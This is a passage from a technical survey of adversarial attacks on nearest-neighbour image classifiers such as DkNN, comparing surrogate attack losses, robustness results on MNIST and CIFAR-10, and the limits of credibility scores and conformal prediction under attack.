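*AdvKNN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) replaces the vote in the attack with a small network, a single fully connected layer, trained to predict how the labels of a representation's neighbours are distributed. Existing attacks such as FGSM and BIM can then follow the network's gradient.

The imitation needs the right training signal. Suppose that 60 of an image's 75 neighbours are 4s and 15 are 9s. A network that learns only the winning label learns "4", which the original classifier already supplies. DkNN adds up neighbours over the layers, so the proportions matter. Li and colleagues therefore trained the imitation mainly on the proportions p(x), here 0.8 and 0.2, with the loss

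$$L=-\lambda\sum_x\log q_t(x)+\sum_x p(x)\,\big(\log p(x)-\log q(x)\big)$$

where q(x) is the imitation's prediction, q_t(x) is the probability it gives the winning label, and λ is 0.3. The second term is zero only when the predicted proportions match the real ones.

They tested the method on MNIST, SVHN and FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, with the same attack settings as Papernot and McDaniel. The table gives DkNN's accuracy under the attack. Without an attack, its accuracy was 98.89% on MNIST, 90.35% on SVHN and 90.28% on FashionMNIST.

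| Dataset | FGSM on the plain network | FGSM with the imitation | BIM on the plain network | BIM with the imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54.90% | 28.08% | 16.80% | 5.97% |
| SVHN | 28.60% | 19.94% | 17.90% | 10.23% |
| FashionMNIST | 31.65% | 24.65% | 16.28% | 12.88% |

These figures show how much an attacker gains by including the neighbours, which Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 tests left open. On MNIST, BIM on the plain network removed 82 percentage points of accuracy, and adding the imitation removed 11 more. On FashionMNIST, the imitation added only about 3 points. When Li and colleagues attacked a kNN vote at a single layer on FashionMNIST, BIM alone did slightly better than BIM with the imitation, reducing accuracy to 5.82% compared with 7.54%.

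They also report reducing DkNN's accuracy on MNIST to 5.71% with a mean L2 change of 1.49, compared with 17.44% and 3.48 for the 2019 attack. The accuracy gap is plausible, but the L2 figure is puzzling. Shifting only 36 pixels by the full budget of 0.25 gives a change of about 1.49, and BIM normally shifts nearly every pixel at once. The two L2 figures may not be comparable.

Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, also used a trained imitation, to attack a detector that looks for defects in photographs of industrial products. The detector cuts each photograph into patches, computes their features with the vision model DINOv2, and scores each patch by its distance to the nearest patch from a few defect-free photographs. Unlike a vote, this distance has a gradient, but Khan and Krawczyk argue that the gradient is too noisy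 because which patch is nearest keeps changing as the image changes. They instead trained a three-layer network, the DistanceProbe, to predict the distance. On held-out patches, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances was above 0.85 in every product category.

They then changed each pixel by up to 8/255, raising the scores of normal patches and lowering those of defective ones. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random defective image scores higher than a random normal one, so guessing gives 50%. With four defect-free photographs, AUROC fell from 97.5% to 25.8% on MVTec-AD, the best known of their three benchmarks, so the detector usually scored normal images above defective ones. Their main tables include no attack that follows the raw distance, so the size of the probe's benefit is unclear from them. The detector also uses no class labels or vote, so the result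 supports the general method but is only weak evidence about DkNN.

A network can also reproduce kNN exactly. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) rewrites a two-class kNN classifier as a three-layer network with the same decision boundary. The network is meant to explain predictions, but an attacker could in principle use its gradients. Its first layer needs a unit for each pair of training examples from opposite classes, so 1,000 examples per class would require a million units.

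### Comparing average distances

Wang and colleagues also wanted a smooth stand-in for the vote, but one that needs no training. Their ASK loss compares the image's distances to each class. At a given layer, let d̄_c be the mean distance from the altered image's representation to K reference examples of class c, namely the K that were nearest to the original image. With the true class y, the loss is

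$$L=\log\Big(1+\sum_{c\neq y}\exp\frac{\bar d_y-\bar d_c}{\tau}\Big)$$

and the attack maximises a weighted sum of these losses over the layers. The loss grows as the image moves away from its own class and towards any other. The constant τ sets how strongly the nearest wrong class dominates. Wang and colleagues also define a version that uses cosine similarity, for which they chose τ = 0.03. A wrong class that is more similar by 0.1 then counts 28 times as much.

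The loss has the same form as the standard training loss for classifiers, with distances in place of class scores, and Wang and colleagues describe it as a surrogate for the expected error of kNN. But it averages distances, while kNN counts votes. Suppose that k = 3, the three true-class references lie at distances 1.0, 1.0 and 5.0, and the three references from a wrong class all lie at 1.2. The wrong class has a much smaller mean distance in the loss, 1.2 against 2.33, but two of the three nearest neighbours are from the true class, so the prediction is still correct.

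Wang and colleagues also link the loss to mutual information, which measures how much the altered image reveals about the examples of its own class. They prove that, up to a constant, this information is at least the negative of the loss. A defender therefore has reason to minimise the loss, because a lower loss guarantees more information. The proof is less useful to an attacker, because raising the loss only lowers the guaranteed minimum, and the information itself may stay high.

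They tested the attack on adversarially trained networks, on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. DkNN searched for five neighbours at one or two of the middle blocks of layers. The attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255. The table shows the remaining accuracy with cosine similarity.

| Dataset | Layers searched | ASK | AdvKNN | 2019 gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
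| CIFAR-10 | block 3 | 35.1% | 58.9% | 60.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | block 4 | 36.7% | 50.5% | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | blocks 3 and 4 | 41.0% | 54.1% | 54.9% |
| Imagenette | block 3 | 34.4% | 58.8% | 51.4% |
| Imagenette | block 4 | 26.7% | 44.9% | 56.5% |
| Imagenette | blocks 3 and 4 | 34.5% | 50.5% | 58.4% |

ASK lowers accuracy far more than the other two attacks in every row, but every attack ran for only 20 steps, and the 2019 attack originally used 400. Running ASK for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 at block 4 only from 36.7% to 36.0%. Wang and colleagues do not report longer runs for the other two attacks, which may have needed them. They also did not test the 2020 version of Sitawarin and Wagner's attack.

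ASK works reasonably well when the attacker doesn't know the defence's settings. If the defence searches block 3 and the attack targets block 4, accuracy is 49.0%, compared with 35.1% when the attack targets block 3. Attacking both blocks lowers it to 38.6%. The choice of reference examples matters more, as it did for the earlier attacks. Choosing the wrong-class references at random instead of by neighbour search raised the accuracy at block 3 on CIFAR-10 from 35.1% to 46.4%.

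The attack failed mostly on images whose 50 nearest neighbours originally all belonged to their true class. Such images made up 87% of the failures, compared with 23% of the successes. The attack was also much weaker on raw MNIST pixels, where even changes of up to 60/255 lowered the accuracy of plain kNN with k = 5 only from 95.5% to 70.5%.

### Choosing between the surrogates

| Attack | What replaces the vote | Main cost | Where it can go wrong |
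|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss, 2020 | which guides lie inside the current threshold | repeated neighbour searches and several starts | local minima; a threshold that is out of date between searches |
| AdvKNN, 2019 | a trained prediction of the neighbours' labels | training a block for each network | images unlike those it was trained on |
| ASK, 2021 | mean distance to references from each class | one neighbour search per image | reference examples that are no longer the nearest; averages that disagree with the vote |
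| DistanceProbe, 2025 | a trained prediction of the nearest distance | extra normal images and training | patches far from those it was trained on |
| Exact search, 2019 | nothing: the vote is exact | a quadratic program for every wrong-label cell | more than a few neighbours; any neural network |

The hinge loss is the closest of the smooth objectives to the real rule, because its threshold is the distance to the k-th neighbour at the last update, so it is the natural choice for measuring the smallest successful change. ASK and AdvKNN are better suited to a fixed budget and a large test set, because neither repeats the neighbour search during the attack. Wang and colleagues say that ASK is around 20 times faster than AdvKNN and the 2019 attack, but they give no timings.

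Unlike the others, the trained surrogates are accurate only near the data they learned from, and an attack deliberately moves images away from those data. Khan and Krawczyk claim that their probe's gradient is faithful only near clean patches. The attacker can check each result against the real classifier, so a poor imitation lowers the attack's success rate but never produces a false success.

Yang and colleagues tested an older surrogate that replaced kNN with a soft nearest-neighbour model, which they attacked by gradient descent. On MNIST 1s and 7s, reduced to 25 numbers per image, the attack needed a mean L-infinity change of 0.262 at k = 1, nearly four times the exact minimum of 0.070. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) concludes that continuous approximations of kNN cannot find the optimal change. The 2020 attack's 11% excess at k = 1 is much smaller,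 although the two tests used different norms and data.

The objectives tested on DkNN itself date from 2019 to 2021, and the 2025 probe targets a different kind of detector. None of these experiments compares the 2020 attack with ASK on the same network. The 2020 attack was designed to find the smallest L2 change on MNIST, while ASK was designed for a fixed L-infinity budget on colour photographs, so their published figures can't show which is stronger.

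## Are nearest-neighbour defences more robust than the networks inside them?

A neighbour lookup protects a network only if an attacker has to change images more to fool it. In 2020, Sitawarin and Wagner tested this on MNIST by running their hinge-loss attack on three defences that look up neighbours in a network's representations. They compared the size of the changes that fooled each defence with the size that fooled the same network without the lookup. DkNN was somewhat more robust than the ordinary network inside it, while the other two defences were about as robust as the networks inside them. All three were less robust than an adversarially trained network.

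### Three ways to use the neighbours

All three defences contain the same small network as the original DkNN, and DkNN keeps its 75 neighbours at each of the four layers.

Single-layer DkNN replaces the network's final layer with a kNN vote. It searches only at the last convolutional layer, where 128 numbers represent each image, and returns the majority label among five neighbours. Sitawarin and Wagner had proposed this defence themselves in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, with k = 75. They reasoned that a robust network can't change its output abruptly, so it has trouble separating two similar images from different classes. They thought a vote on top of robust features might lose less accuracy because it can switch classes over a short distance.

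In *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019) propose the third defence, which is meant for photographs. They assume that an adversarial perturbation pushes an image away from the set of natural images, so they classify the natural images nearest to it instead.

1. Compute the image's features at one layer of a ResNet-50, average them over nearby positions, and compress the result to 256 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the features vary most.
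2. Find the 50 images with the closest compressed features in a database of web images, which held a billion images in their best system.
3. Average the class probabilities that the network gives those 50 images, and return the class with the highest average.

The database images need no human labels, because the network supplies the probabilities. For MNIST, Sitawarin and Wagner used the training set as the database. They joined the features of all three convolutional layers, compressed them to 64 numbers and gave each of the 50 neighbours equal weight.

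### The comparison

For each model, Sitawarin and Wagner took the first 100 test images that it classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to each image that would make the model mislabel it. The table shows the mean L2 size of these changes, so a higher number means a more robust model. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack on the networks without a lookup, and both their 2019 attack and the new one on every other model. A percentage in brackets is the share of images on which the attack succeeded, where it was below 100%.

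| Model | Clean accuracy | Carlini-Wagner | 2019 attack | 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 98.78% | 1.40 | | |
| Adversarially trained network | 96.47% | 2.83 | | |
| kNN on pixels, k = 5 | 96.71% | | 3.32 (97%) | 2.19 |
| DkNN | 98.77% | | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| Single-layer DkNN | 99.10% | | 2.10 (94%) | 1.52 |
| Dubey and colleagues' scheme | 98.38% | | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| DkNN, adversarially trained features | 97.73% | | 2.68 | 2.46 |
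| Single-layer DkNN, adversarially trained features | 98.71% | | 2.93 (97%) | 2.30 |
| Dubey and colleagues' scheme, adversarially trained features | 96.80% | | 2.70 | 2.40 |

DkNN forces an attacker to make changes 26% larger than the plain network does, and single-layer DkNN forces changes 9% larger. Dubey and colleagues' scheme is 10% easier to fool than the network inside it. Adversarial training alone doubles the size of the changes an attacker needs.

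Sitawarin and Wagner give no margins of error, but their 2019 test of a similar plain network on the whole test set allows a rough estimate. That network classified 78% of the images correctly against changes of size up to 1, and 14% at size 2. This fits a standard deviation of about 0.5 across images in the size of change needed to fool the network. The mean over 100 images then has a standard error of about 0.05, and the difference between two such means has one of about 0.07. DkNN's lead of 0.36 is five times that. The other two defences' gaps, 0.12 and 0.14, are less than twice the standard error and may be mostly chance, although the real error should be smaller because the models share nearly all their test images.

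DkNN's lead against this attack is therefore probably real, but it is modest and concerns only the predicted label. Sitawarin and Wagner counted an image as successful regardless of its credibility, and the changes to the image become much larger when the attacker also needs high credibility.

### Why pixels did better than plain features

Without adversarial training, the most robust model in the table is kNN on raw pixels, at 2.19, probably because no network magnifies small changes before the lookup. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* measures this magnification as the largest factor by which a representation can enlarge a tiny change to the pixels. This factor averages 26 at the third layer of a plain network and is 1 on raw pixels by definition. A network that magnifies changes 26 times gives the attacker an obvious advantage, although a larger factor doesn't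 always mean a weaker defence, because the distances between classes also differ between representations.

The pixel-space figure also depends on how well separated MNIST's classes are. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) studied two-class kNN as the training set grows without limit. If k stays fixed, the smallest change to an input that flips the prediction shrinks to zero wherever identical inputs could have either label.

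If 10% of the training examples around an image have the other label and k = 5, the probability that at least three of the five neighbours have the other label is 0.0086, or about one small neighbourhood in 117. As the training examples become denser, the nearest such neighbourhood gets closer to the image, and the attacker only has to move the image there. Accuracy hardly suffers, because a random input seldom lands in one of these neighbourhoods.

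Where the label is certain, this argument doesn't apply, and kNN can be robust even with a small k. Most handwritten digits are unambiguous, so a figure well above zero at k = 5 is no surprise. For data with overlapping classes, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that kNN becomes as robust as the best possible classifier if k grows at least as fast as

$$\sqrt{d\,n\log n}$$

where d is the number of input dimensions and n the number of training examples. For MNIST, with d = 784 and n = 60,000, this is about 22,700, ignoring a constant factor. Each digit has only about 6,000 training images, so at most about a quarter of the votes could come from the right class. They call such values too high for practical use, and whether robustness really requires so many neighbours is an open question.

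The 2.19 is again only the smallest change that the attack found, and a geometric search such as the one by Sitawarin and colleagues might find a smaller one. The true minimum would have to be about 20% lower to match DkNN's 1.75. A large pixel change may also alter what a person sees. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an attack on pixel kNN that moves an image away from its neighbours in the true class and towards those in other classes, and reports that the results begin to look like digits of the target class. Some of pixel kNN's apparent robustness may therefore arise because the attack has to change the digit itself. Pixel kNN is also less accurate, misclassifying 3.3% of ordinary test digits compared with 1.2% for the plain network.

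### Searching adversarially trained features

A neighbour lookup can use the features of an adversarially trained network. Sitawarin and Wagner trained such a network on perturbations of L2 size up to 3, found in 40 gradient steps. All three defences were much more robust with its features than with ordinary ones, with means of 2.46, 2.30 and 2.40. This fits the sensitivity measurements in the 2019 tests, where adversarial training reduced the magnification at the third layer from 26 to 1.8.

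But the adversarially trained network without a lookup reached 2.83. Replacing its last layer with a vote made it easier to fool, and so did pooling votes over all the layers. In the 2019 tests, the size of the smallest change that fooled the network varied about twice as much between images for an adversarially trained network as for a plain one, so the standard error of a difference is about 0.16 here. The three defences fall short of 2.83 by 0.36 to 0.53, all more than two standard errors.

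The lookup does help accuracy on unaltered images. Adversarial training increased the network's error rate from 1.2% to 3.5%, and single-layer DkNN on the same features reduced it to 1.3%. The 2019 paper found a similar gain and suggested that adversarial training may force a network to use features that images of one class share, so that its representations form tighter clusters, which suit a neighbour vote.

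It is unclear whether this trade-off is worthwhile, because the comparison includes only one adversarially trained network. A developer could also trade robustness for accuracy by training against smaller perturbations. If a network trained that way matched single-layer DkNN's 98.7% accuracy and it took changes of 2.30 or more to fool it, the lookup would add nothing. Sitawarin and Wagner did not test this. Their comparison also favours adversarial training in one respect, because it measures L2 changes and the network was trained on L2 changes.

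### How a weak attack changed the ranking

Under the 2019 attack, single-layer DkNN on adversarially trained features scored 2.93, slightly better than adversarial training alone at 2.83. Under the 2020 attack, the same model scored 2.30. Whether DkNN appeared to improve on adversarial training or weaken it therefore depended entirely on the attack used. The 2019 attack had also failed on 3% of the images with no limit on the size of the change, a warning sign that the attack was weak.

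The older attack also put the defences in the wrong order. On ordinary features, single-layer DkNN ranked first and DkNN last under the older attack, but DkNN came first under the new one. The same switch happened on adversarially trained features. DkNN's figures fell by only 12% and 8% under the new attack, the smallest drops in the two groups, while the scheme of Dubey and colleagues fell by 37% on ordinary features. One reason could be that the sigmoid suited DkNN's cosine distances better than the Euclidean distances that the other schemes originally used. So a defence may look strong because it differs from the one the attack was built for.

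The first claims for single-layer DkNN can look convincing. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* reports a mean of 3.04 with the lookup on L2-trained features, against 2.91 for the trained network alone. The attack's objective used only distances to the guides, because the threshold function had made no noticeable difference and was dropped.

Sitawarin and Wagner checked their gradient attack against the boundary attack, which uses only a model's output labels. The gradient attack failed this check on a network trained on L-infinity perturbations, where the boundary attack found far smaller changes, of about 2.0. On the L2-trained network the two attacks roughly agreed, and Sitawarin and Wagner treated the result as sound. But two weak attacks can agree while both miss much smaller changes.

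The paper also claimed a large gain on CIFAR-10, from 1.24 for the adversarially trained network to 2.30 with the lookup. The 2020 comparison covers only MNIST, so it gives no CIFAR-10 figure for the stronger attack. The designers have since called the reported results inaccurate and say the method offers no significant improvement over adversarial training, except possibly in clean accuracy.

### Attacking a pooled and compressed lookup

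Pooling and PCA might seem to shield the lookup from gradients, but both are linear operations. Let φ(x) be the pooled features of an image x, and A the matrix that compresses them. PCA also subtracts a fixed mean from the features, but this cancels when the attacker compares the altered image x′ with a guide g. The distance that Sitawarin and Wagner use therefore reduces to

$$\|A\,(\phi(x')-\phi(g))\|_2$$

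which has a gradient with respect to the pixels of x′. The attacker puts this distance into the hinge loss and proceeds as for plain kNN, since there is only one lookup. Compression may even help, because the attacker has to move only 64 numbers near those of the wrong class, whereas DkNN's first layer alone has 12,544. That would be consistent with the scheme's low score of 1.26, although no experiment isolates the effect of the compression.

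Dubey and colleagues had already found that their defence gives only limited protection against an attacker who knows the defence and has the same database of a billion images. They tested this with two attacks that use the defender's neighbours. One adds the neighbours' classification loss to the ordinary loss, and the other works on the distances between the image's features and those of its neighbours. When the attacker knew the network but not the defence, the defence classified 46.2% of attacked ImageNet images correctly, compared with 3.8% for an undefended ResNet-50. (The change was 6% of the image's L2 norm.)

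They think the defence may still be practical if the database stays secret. In their tests with a database of 500 million images, accuracy fell rapidly as the attacker's images overlapped more with the defender's. In the MNIST tests, by contrast, the attacker has the whole training set.

Their two attacks were probably not the strongest possible. Both ran for ten steps and started from a set of neighbours found beforehand. As printed, the formulas also take gradients with respect to the neighbours' pixels instead of those of the image under attack, which at best indirectly shows how to change that image. Sitawarin and Wagner say their attack has a clear advantage because it updates its guides and uses a threshold.

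Even so, they do not conclude that the ImageNet scheme would fail in the same way, as they tested it only on MNIST. Their version also differs from the original in important ways. Dubey and colleagues searched one layer at a time, usually a late one, and gave more weight to neighbours that the network classified confidently. Their defence also depended on a huge database. Accuracy on attacked images was 46.2% with a billion web images, but 28.6% with only the 1.3 million ImageNet training images. A test with the MNIST training set gives little evidence of what a database of a billion images adds.

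### Two kinds of attack in one table

The comparison between rows is fair only if the attacks miss the minimum perturbation by similar proportions. The networks without a nearest-neighbour lookup were tested with a different attack from the defences, and nobody knows how far either attack is from the minimum on these models.

Of the two main findings, DkNN's lead over the plain network is more vulnerable to this problem. It would vanish if the new attack's changes were 26% too large and the Carlini-Wagner changes were already minimal. An attack that has to move representations at four layers at once could plausibly miss by that much. The advantage of adversarial training over the defences is safer, because any weakness in the new attack makes the defences look better than they are. DkNN on adversarially trained features would match the adversarially trained network only if the Carlini-Wagner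 changes were at least 15% too large. If the new attack's changes were also 11% too large, as they were on pixels at k = 1, that figure would rise to 27%.

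## Can an adversarial example also earn a high credibility score?

In the comparisons so far, an attack succeeded as soon as the label changed. DkNN also gives each prediction a credibility score, which is the share of calibration images that fit their own label no better than the input fits the predicted one. A defender can reject any input whose credibility falls below a chosen threshold, so the attacker has to change the label while keeping the credibility above that threshold. These aims conflict because an attack that minimises the change to the input stops when the wrong class has only just overtaken the true one, and up to half of the neighbours may still have other labels.

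### A threshold is a limit on dissenters

Credibility looks harder to attack than the vote because it also depends on the calibration set. For any fixed threshold t, though, it comes down to a count. Sort the calibration nonconformities from the largest, α₍₁₎, downwards. Then

$$p_j(x)\ge t\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \alpha(x,j)\le\alpha_{(r)},\qquad r=\lceil t\,|A|\rceil$$

With 750 calibration images and a threshold of 0.1, DkNN accepts an input if its nonconformity is no larger than the 75th largest calibration value. In the earlier toy case, the calibration values were six 0s, two 1s, a 2 and a 4. The third largest is 1, so a threshold of 0.3 would accept an input if at most one of its ten neighbours had a label other than the predicted one.

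A white-box attacker knows the calibration set and can look up this limit before starting the optimisation. The attacker then only has to win enough votes, so the methods that give the vote a gradient also work for credibility.

### How credible were the 2019 attacks?

In their 2019 experiments on MNIST, Sitawarin and Wagner measured the mean credibility of the images that fooled DkNN.

| Input | Mean L2 size of the change | Mean credibility |
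|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | | 0.66 |
| Mean attack | 4.408 | 0.02 |
| 2018 attack, L2 penalty | 3.459 | 0.02 |
| 2018 attack, L-infinity 0.2 | 2.660 | 0.08 |
| 2018 attack, L2 about 3.48 | 3.435 | 0.14 |
| Gradient attack, L2 penalty | 2.164 | 0.05 |
| Gradient attack, L-infinity 0.2 | 3.476 | 0.10 |
| Gradient attack, L2 about 3.48 | 3.375 | 0.38 |

A large change doesn't guarantee high credibility. The mean attack makes the largest changes in the table but has the lowest score, because it stops as soon as the label flips. The gradient attack also limits the change, through an L2 penalty, and its images have a mean credibility of 0.05. Removing the penalty for changes of up to about 3.48 raised mean credibility almost eightfold, to 0.38.

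The 2018 attack reached a credibility score of only 0.14 with changes of the same size. The gradient attack's credibility also grows much faster as the L-infinity budget increases. Sitawarin and Wagner suggest this is because the attack steers towards 75 training images instead of one.

About 55% of clean test digits have a DkNN credibility between 0.9 and 1. Credibility is a rank, so this many digits can share the top tenth of the scale only if a large group ties for first place. They probably tie because all 300 of their neighbours have the same label. If this were true of 57% of digits and the rest were spread evenly between 0 and 0.43, the mean credibility would be 0.57 + 0.43 × 0.215 = 0.66, which matches the measured mean for clean digits. On that assumption, a single neighbour with a different label lowers the credibility from 1 to about 0.43.

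### What a threshold of 0.1 catches

Most of the adversarial images in the 2019 test had a credibility below 0.1, so Sitawarin and Wagner tried rejecting every input below that threshold. Accuracy on clean digits fell from 98.83% to 91.15%, counting each rejected digit as an error. Of the adversarial images, 28% still passed at an L-infinity budget of 0.2 and 43% at 0.3.

The table converts these shares into counts for 100 inputs of each kind, on the assumption that the 28% and 43% refer to images whose label the attack changed.

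| 100 inputs | Wrong predictions without a threshold | Wrong predictions accepted at 0.1 | Correct predictions rejected at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 1 | at most 1 | 8 |
| Attacked, L-infinity 0.2 | 83 | 23 | not reported |
| Attacked, L-infinity 0.3 | 100 | 43 | 0 |

If the 28% instead refers to all attacked images, including the 17 per 100 that DkNN still classified correctly, the number of undetected errors at 0.2 is between 11 and 28 per 100. The figure for 0.3 doesn't change, because the attack succeeded on every image at that setting.

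The threshold therefore stops most of these attacks but leaves far more errors than is acceptable on MNIST. The images that pass aren't highly credible. The mean credibility at 0.2 is 0.10, so the accepted images would average only 0.37 even if all the rejected ones scored zero. A stricter threshold would catch more of them but also reject more clean digits.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If an attacker alters one input in 100, using the 0.2 budget, the threshold catches about 0.6 attacks per 100 inputs and rejects 7.6 clean digits that DkNN had classified correctly, or about 13 for every attack caught. Low credibility is also a poor indicator of ordinary mistakes. DkNN misclassified only 1.17% of clean digits, so it had correctly classified at least 87% of the clean digits that the threshold rejected.

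The threshold largely determines how many clean digits the defence rejects. Suppose we rank the 750 calibration images and one new clean digit by how badly each fits its true label. If the new digit comes from the same source as the calibration images, it is equally likely to hold any rank. The p-value of its true label falls below 0.1 only if fewer than 75 of the other images fit at least as badly. At most 75 of the 751 images can meet that condition, so the probability is at most 75/751, or about 10%. Credibility is the largest p-value of any label, so it falls below 0.1 no more often than that. Sitawarin and Wagner's figures imply that between 7.7% and 8.9% of clean digits had credibility below 0.1.

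Sitawarin and Wagner expect a threshold to be even less attractive for house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs (GTSRB), where more of the legitimate images have low credibility. At a threshold of 0.1, however, the 10% ceiling on rejected clean images applies to any dataset whose calibration images come from the same source as the inputs, so the share rejected can't be much higher than on MNIST. The difference matters more at higher thresholds, and SVHN may need one. In tests by Papernot and McDaniel, DkNN trained on SVHN gave a mean credibility of 15% to CIFAR-10 photographs, which contain no digits, and 18% to rotated house numbers. A threshold of 0.1 therefore lets some of these inputs through even when no attacker has tried to raise their scores.

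In their workshop slides, Sitawarin and Wagner call the score "Promising but not very effective currently". They still consider it a more robust signal than the softmax score.

### How much more change does high credibility require?

The images from the 2020 attack also had very low credibility. To find out what a high score would require, Sitawarin and Wagner changed the attack to save an image only if DkNN misclassified it and enough of its neighbours came from the target class.

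| Requirement | Credibility | Mean L2 size | Compared with no requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label only | very low | 1.75 | |
| At least about 98% of neighbours from the target class | 0.275 or more | 3.39 | 1.9 times |
| All neighbours from the target class | 1.0 | 4.03 | 2.3 times |

An L2 size of 1.75 is equivalent to turning three black pixels fully white. A size of 3.39 is equivalent to turning between 11 and 12 pixels white, and a size of 4.03 to turning 16 white.

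DkNN consults 300 neighbours, so if 98% of them support an image's label, about six do not. Most clean digits have almost no dissenting neighbours, so an image with six ranks below about 72% of the calibration set, giving it a credibility of only 0.275.

Because at most six neighbours in total can dissent, at least 69 of the 75 at the first layer must belong to the target class. An attack that only has to change the predicted label can leave the first layer's neighbours in the true class.

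With a credibility requirement, DkNN appears to beat adversarial training. Fooling the adversarially trained network in the same study took changes of 2.83 on average, while fooling DkNN with a credibility of 0.275 takes changes of 3.39, which is 20% larger. But the defender must then reject every input below 0.275, which can be up to about 27% of clean digits. The adversarially trained network misclassifies 3.5% of clean digits and rejects none. A fair comparison would let it reject its least certain inputs as well, but Sitawarin and Wagner did not run one. They also did not report the size of change needed to pass a threshold of 0.1, which allows more than six neighbours with a different label and should require changes smaller than 3.39.

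### Is a credible forgery still a forgery?

Sitawarin and Wagner describe changes of this size as "clearly visible to humans" and say they contain features of the target class. If so, these images are no longer adversarial in the usual sense, and the score is working as intended. They conclude that credibility may be a good filter for L2 attacks on MNIST.

Some evidence from unaltered images supports the same conclusion. Papernot and McDaniel searched the MNIST and SVHN test sets for images to which DkNN gave high credibility under a label other than the official one. In the examples they print, the official label was either wrong or doubtful. One was a 4 that the dataset lists as a 9, and another was probably a 5 that the writer had corrected into a 0. High credibility for an unexpected label can therefore reveal what an unaltered image really shows. This is weaker evidence about attacked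 images, because an optimiser has altered them to raise the score.

Changes of the same L2 size can be conspicuous or hard to see. In the 2019 images with an L-infinity budget of 0.2, the changes had a mean L2 size of 3.476, slightly more than the 3.39 in the 2020 test. The digits in those images usually looked the same as before to a person, yet 28% of the images passed the threshold of 0.1. The visible damage in the 2020 test may therefore be partly due to the choice of an L2 limit. However, Sitawarin and Wagner don't say whether the images that passed in 2019 were among those that still looked normal, and the passing images had lower scores than the 2020 test required.

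The other difficulty is that neither attack was built to raise credibility. Sitawarin and Wagner say so about the 2019 version, which they designed to find adversarial examples with minimal distortion. They list three simple adjustments that might raise the score:

- using more guides, so that the attack brings in more examples of the wrong class than the bare 75
- running more iterations, since the optimiser can go on winning votes after the label has changed
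- setting a smaller threshold distance, which pulls the guides closer and leaves less room for examples of the true class

In 2020 Sitawarin and Wagner changed only which images the attack saved. The loss still penalised large changes, and the attack still picked its guides by their first-layer representations and used the same ones at every layer. At a later layer, the true-class examples nearest to the altered image may not be among those guides, so nothing in the loss moves the image away from them. A few such examples hardly affect the label but can greatly lower the credibility score. Sitawarin and Wagner say that a better way of picking guides, or a better attack, might overturn their favourable view of the score.

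The measured changes are therefore upper limits on what a capable attacker would need. The attack improvements of 2020 may also not have helped against the credibility test. The new attack reduced the change needed to alter DkNN's label from 1.99 to 1.75, but it needed 3.39 to guarantee a credibility of 0.275, while the 2019 attack had reached a mean of 0.38 with changes of 3.375. The two credibility figures aren't strictly comparable, because 0.275 is a minimum for each image, 0.38 is an average, and the systems were separate. Either credibility at this level really requires a change of about 3.4, or both attacks missed smaller changes for the same reason.

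An attack aimed at the score would choose its guides separately at each layer and count the neighbours, across all four layers, whose labels differ from the predicted class. It would stop once that total fell below the limit implied by the calibration set. People who had not seen the original digits could then label the resulting images. If they still read most of the high-credibility images as the original digit, the case for the score would fail. Otherwise, the case would have much stronger support than the researchers' own impressions.

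### Why the p-value gives no guarantee under attack

The error estimates of conformal prediction, the framework behind credibility, are valid only if new inputs come from the same source as the calibration data. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that any reordering of the data is equally probable. Under that assumption, as *Conformal Blindness* (2026) puts the standard result, conformal p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The ranking argument about the 751 images is an instance of it. (DkNN counts ties in the input's favour, which is why its clean scores average 0.66 instead of 0.5.)

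An attacker who chooses the image after seeing the calibration set also chooses its rank, which is then no longer random.

Even on clean data, the guarantee limits only false alarms, meaning how often a genuine input gets a low p-value for its true label. It does not limit how often a wrong label gets a high p-value. That rate depends on how well the neighbours separate the classes, which is what an attack on the representations changes.

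Recent research on conformal prediction mostly studies prediction sets instead of single credibility scores. A prediction set contains every label whose p-value reaches a chosen level. If the level is 0.1, the set contains the true label of a clean input at least about 90% of the time, a property called coverage. The set is empty exactly when the input's credibility is below 0.1.

Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, measured what an attack does to coverage. They calibrated a network on clean CIFAR-10 images for 90% coverage, and on attacked images the true label was in the set only about 30% of the time. Their nonconformity came from the network's softmax output, whereas DkNN's comes from neighbours, but the reason for the failure applies to both. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*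 (2026), which deals with malicious network traffic, expresses it in one line:

$$\Pr(\text{true label in the set})=F_{\mathrm{adv}}(\hat q)<F_{\mathrm{clean}}(\hat q)\approx 1-\alpha$$

Here q̂ is the largest nonconformity that the set accepts, α is the permitted error rate, and F is the share of inputs whose nonconformity with their true label is at most q̂. The defender computes q̂ from clean data, so it stays the same when an attack raises an input's nonconformity with its true label. In the extreme case, coverage falls to zero.

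When an attack on DkNN changes the label, at least half of the 300 neighbours lie outside the true class. On MNIST, very few calibration images have that many neighbours outside their own class, so the true label's p-value is close to zero. As a rough estimate from the 2019 results, DkNN's output, read as a 90% prediction set, would contain the true label for at most about 17% of the digits attacked at an L-infinity budget of 0.2, and for almost none at 0.3.

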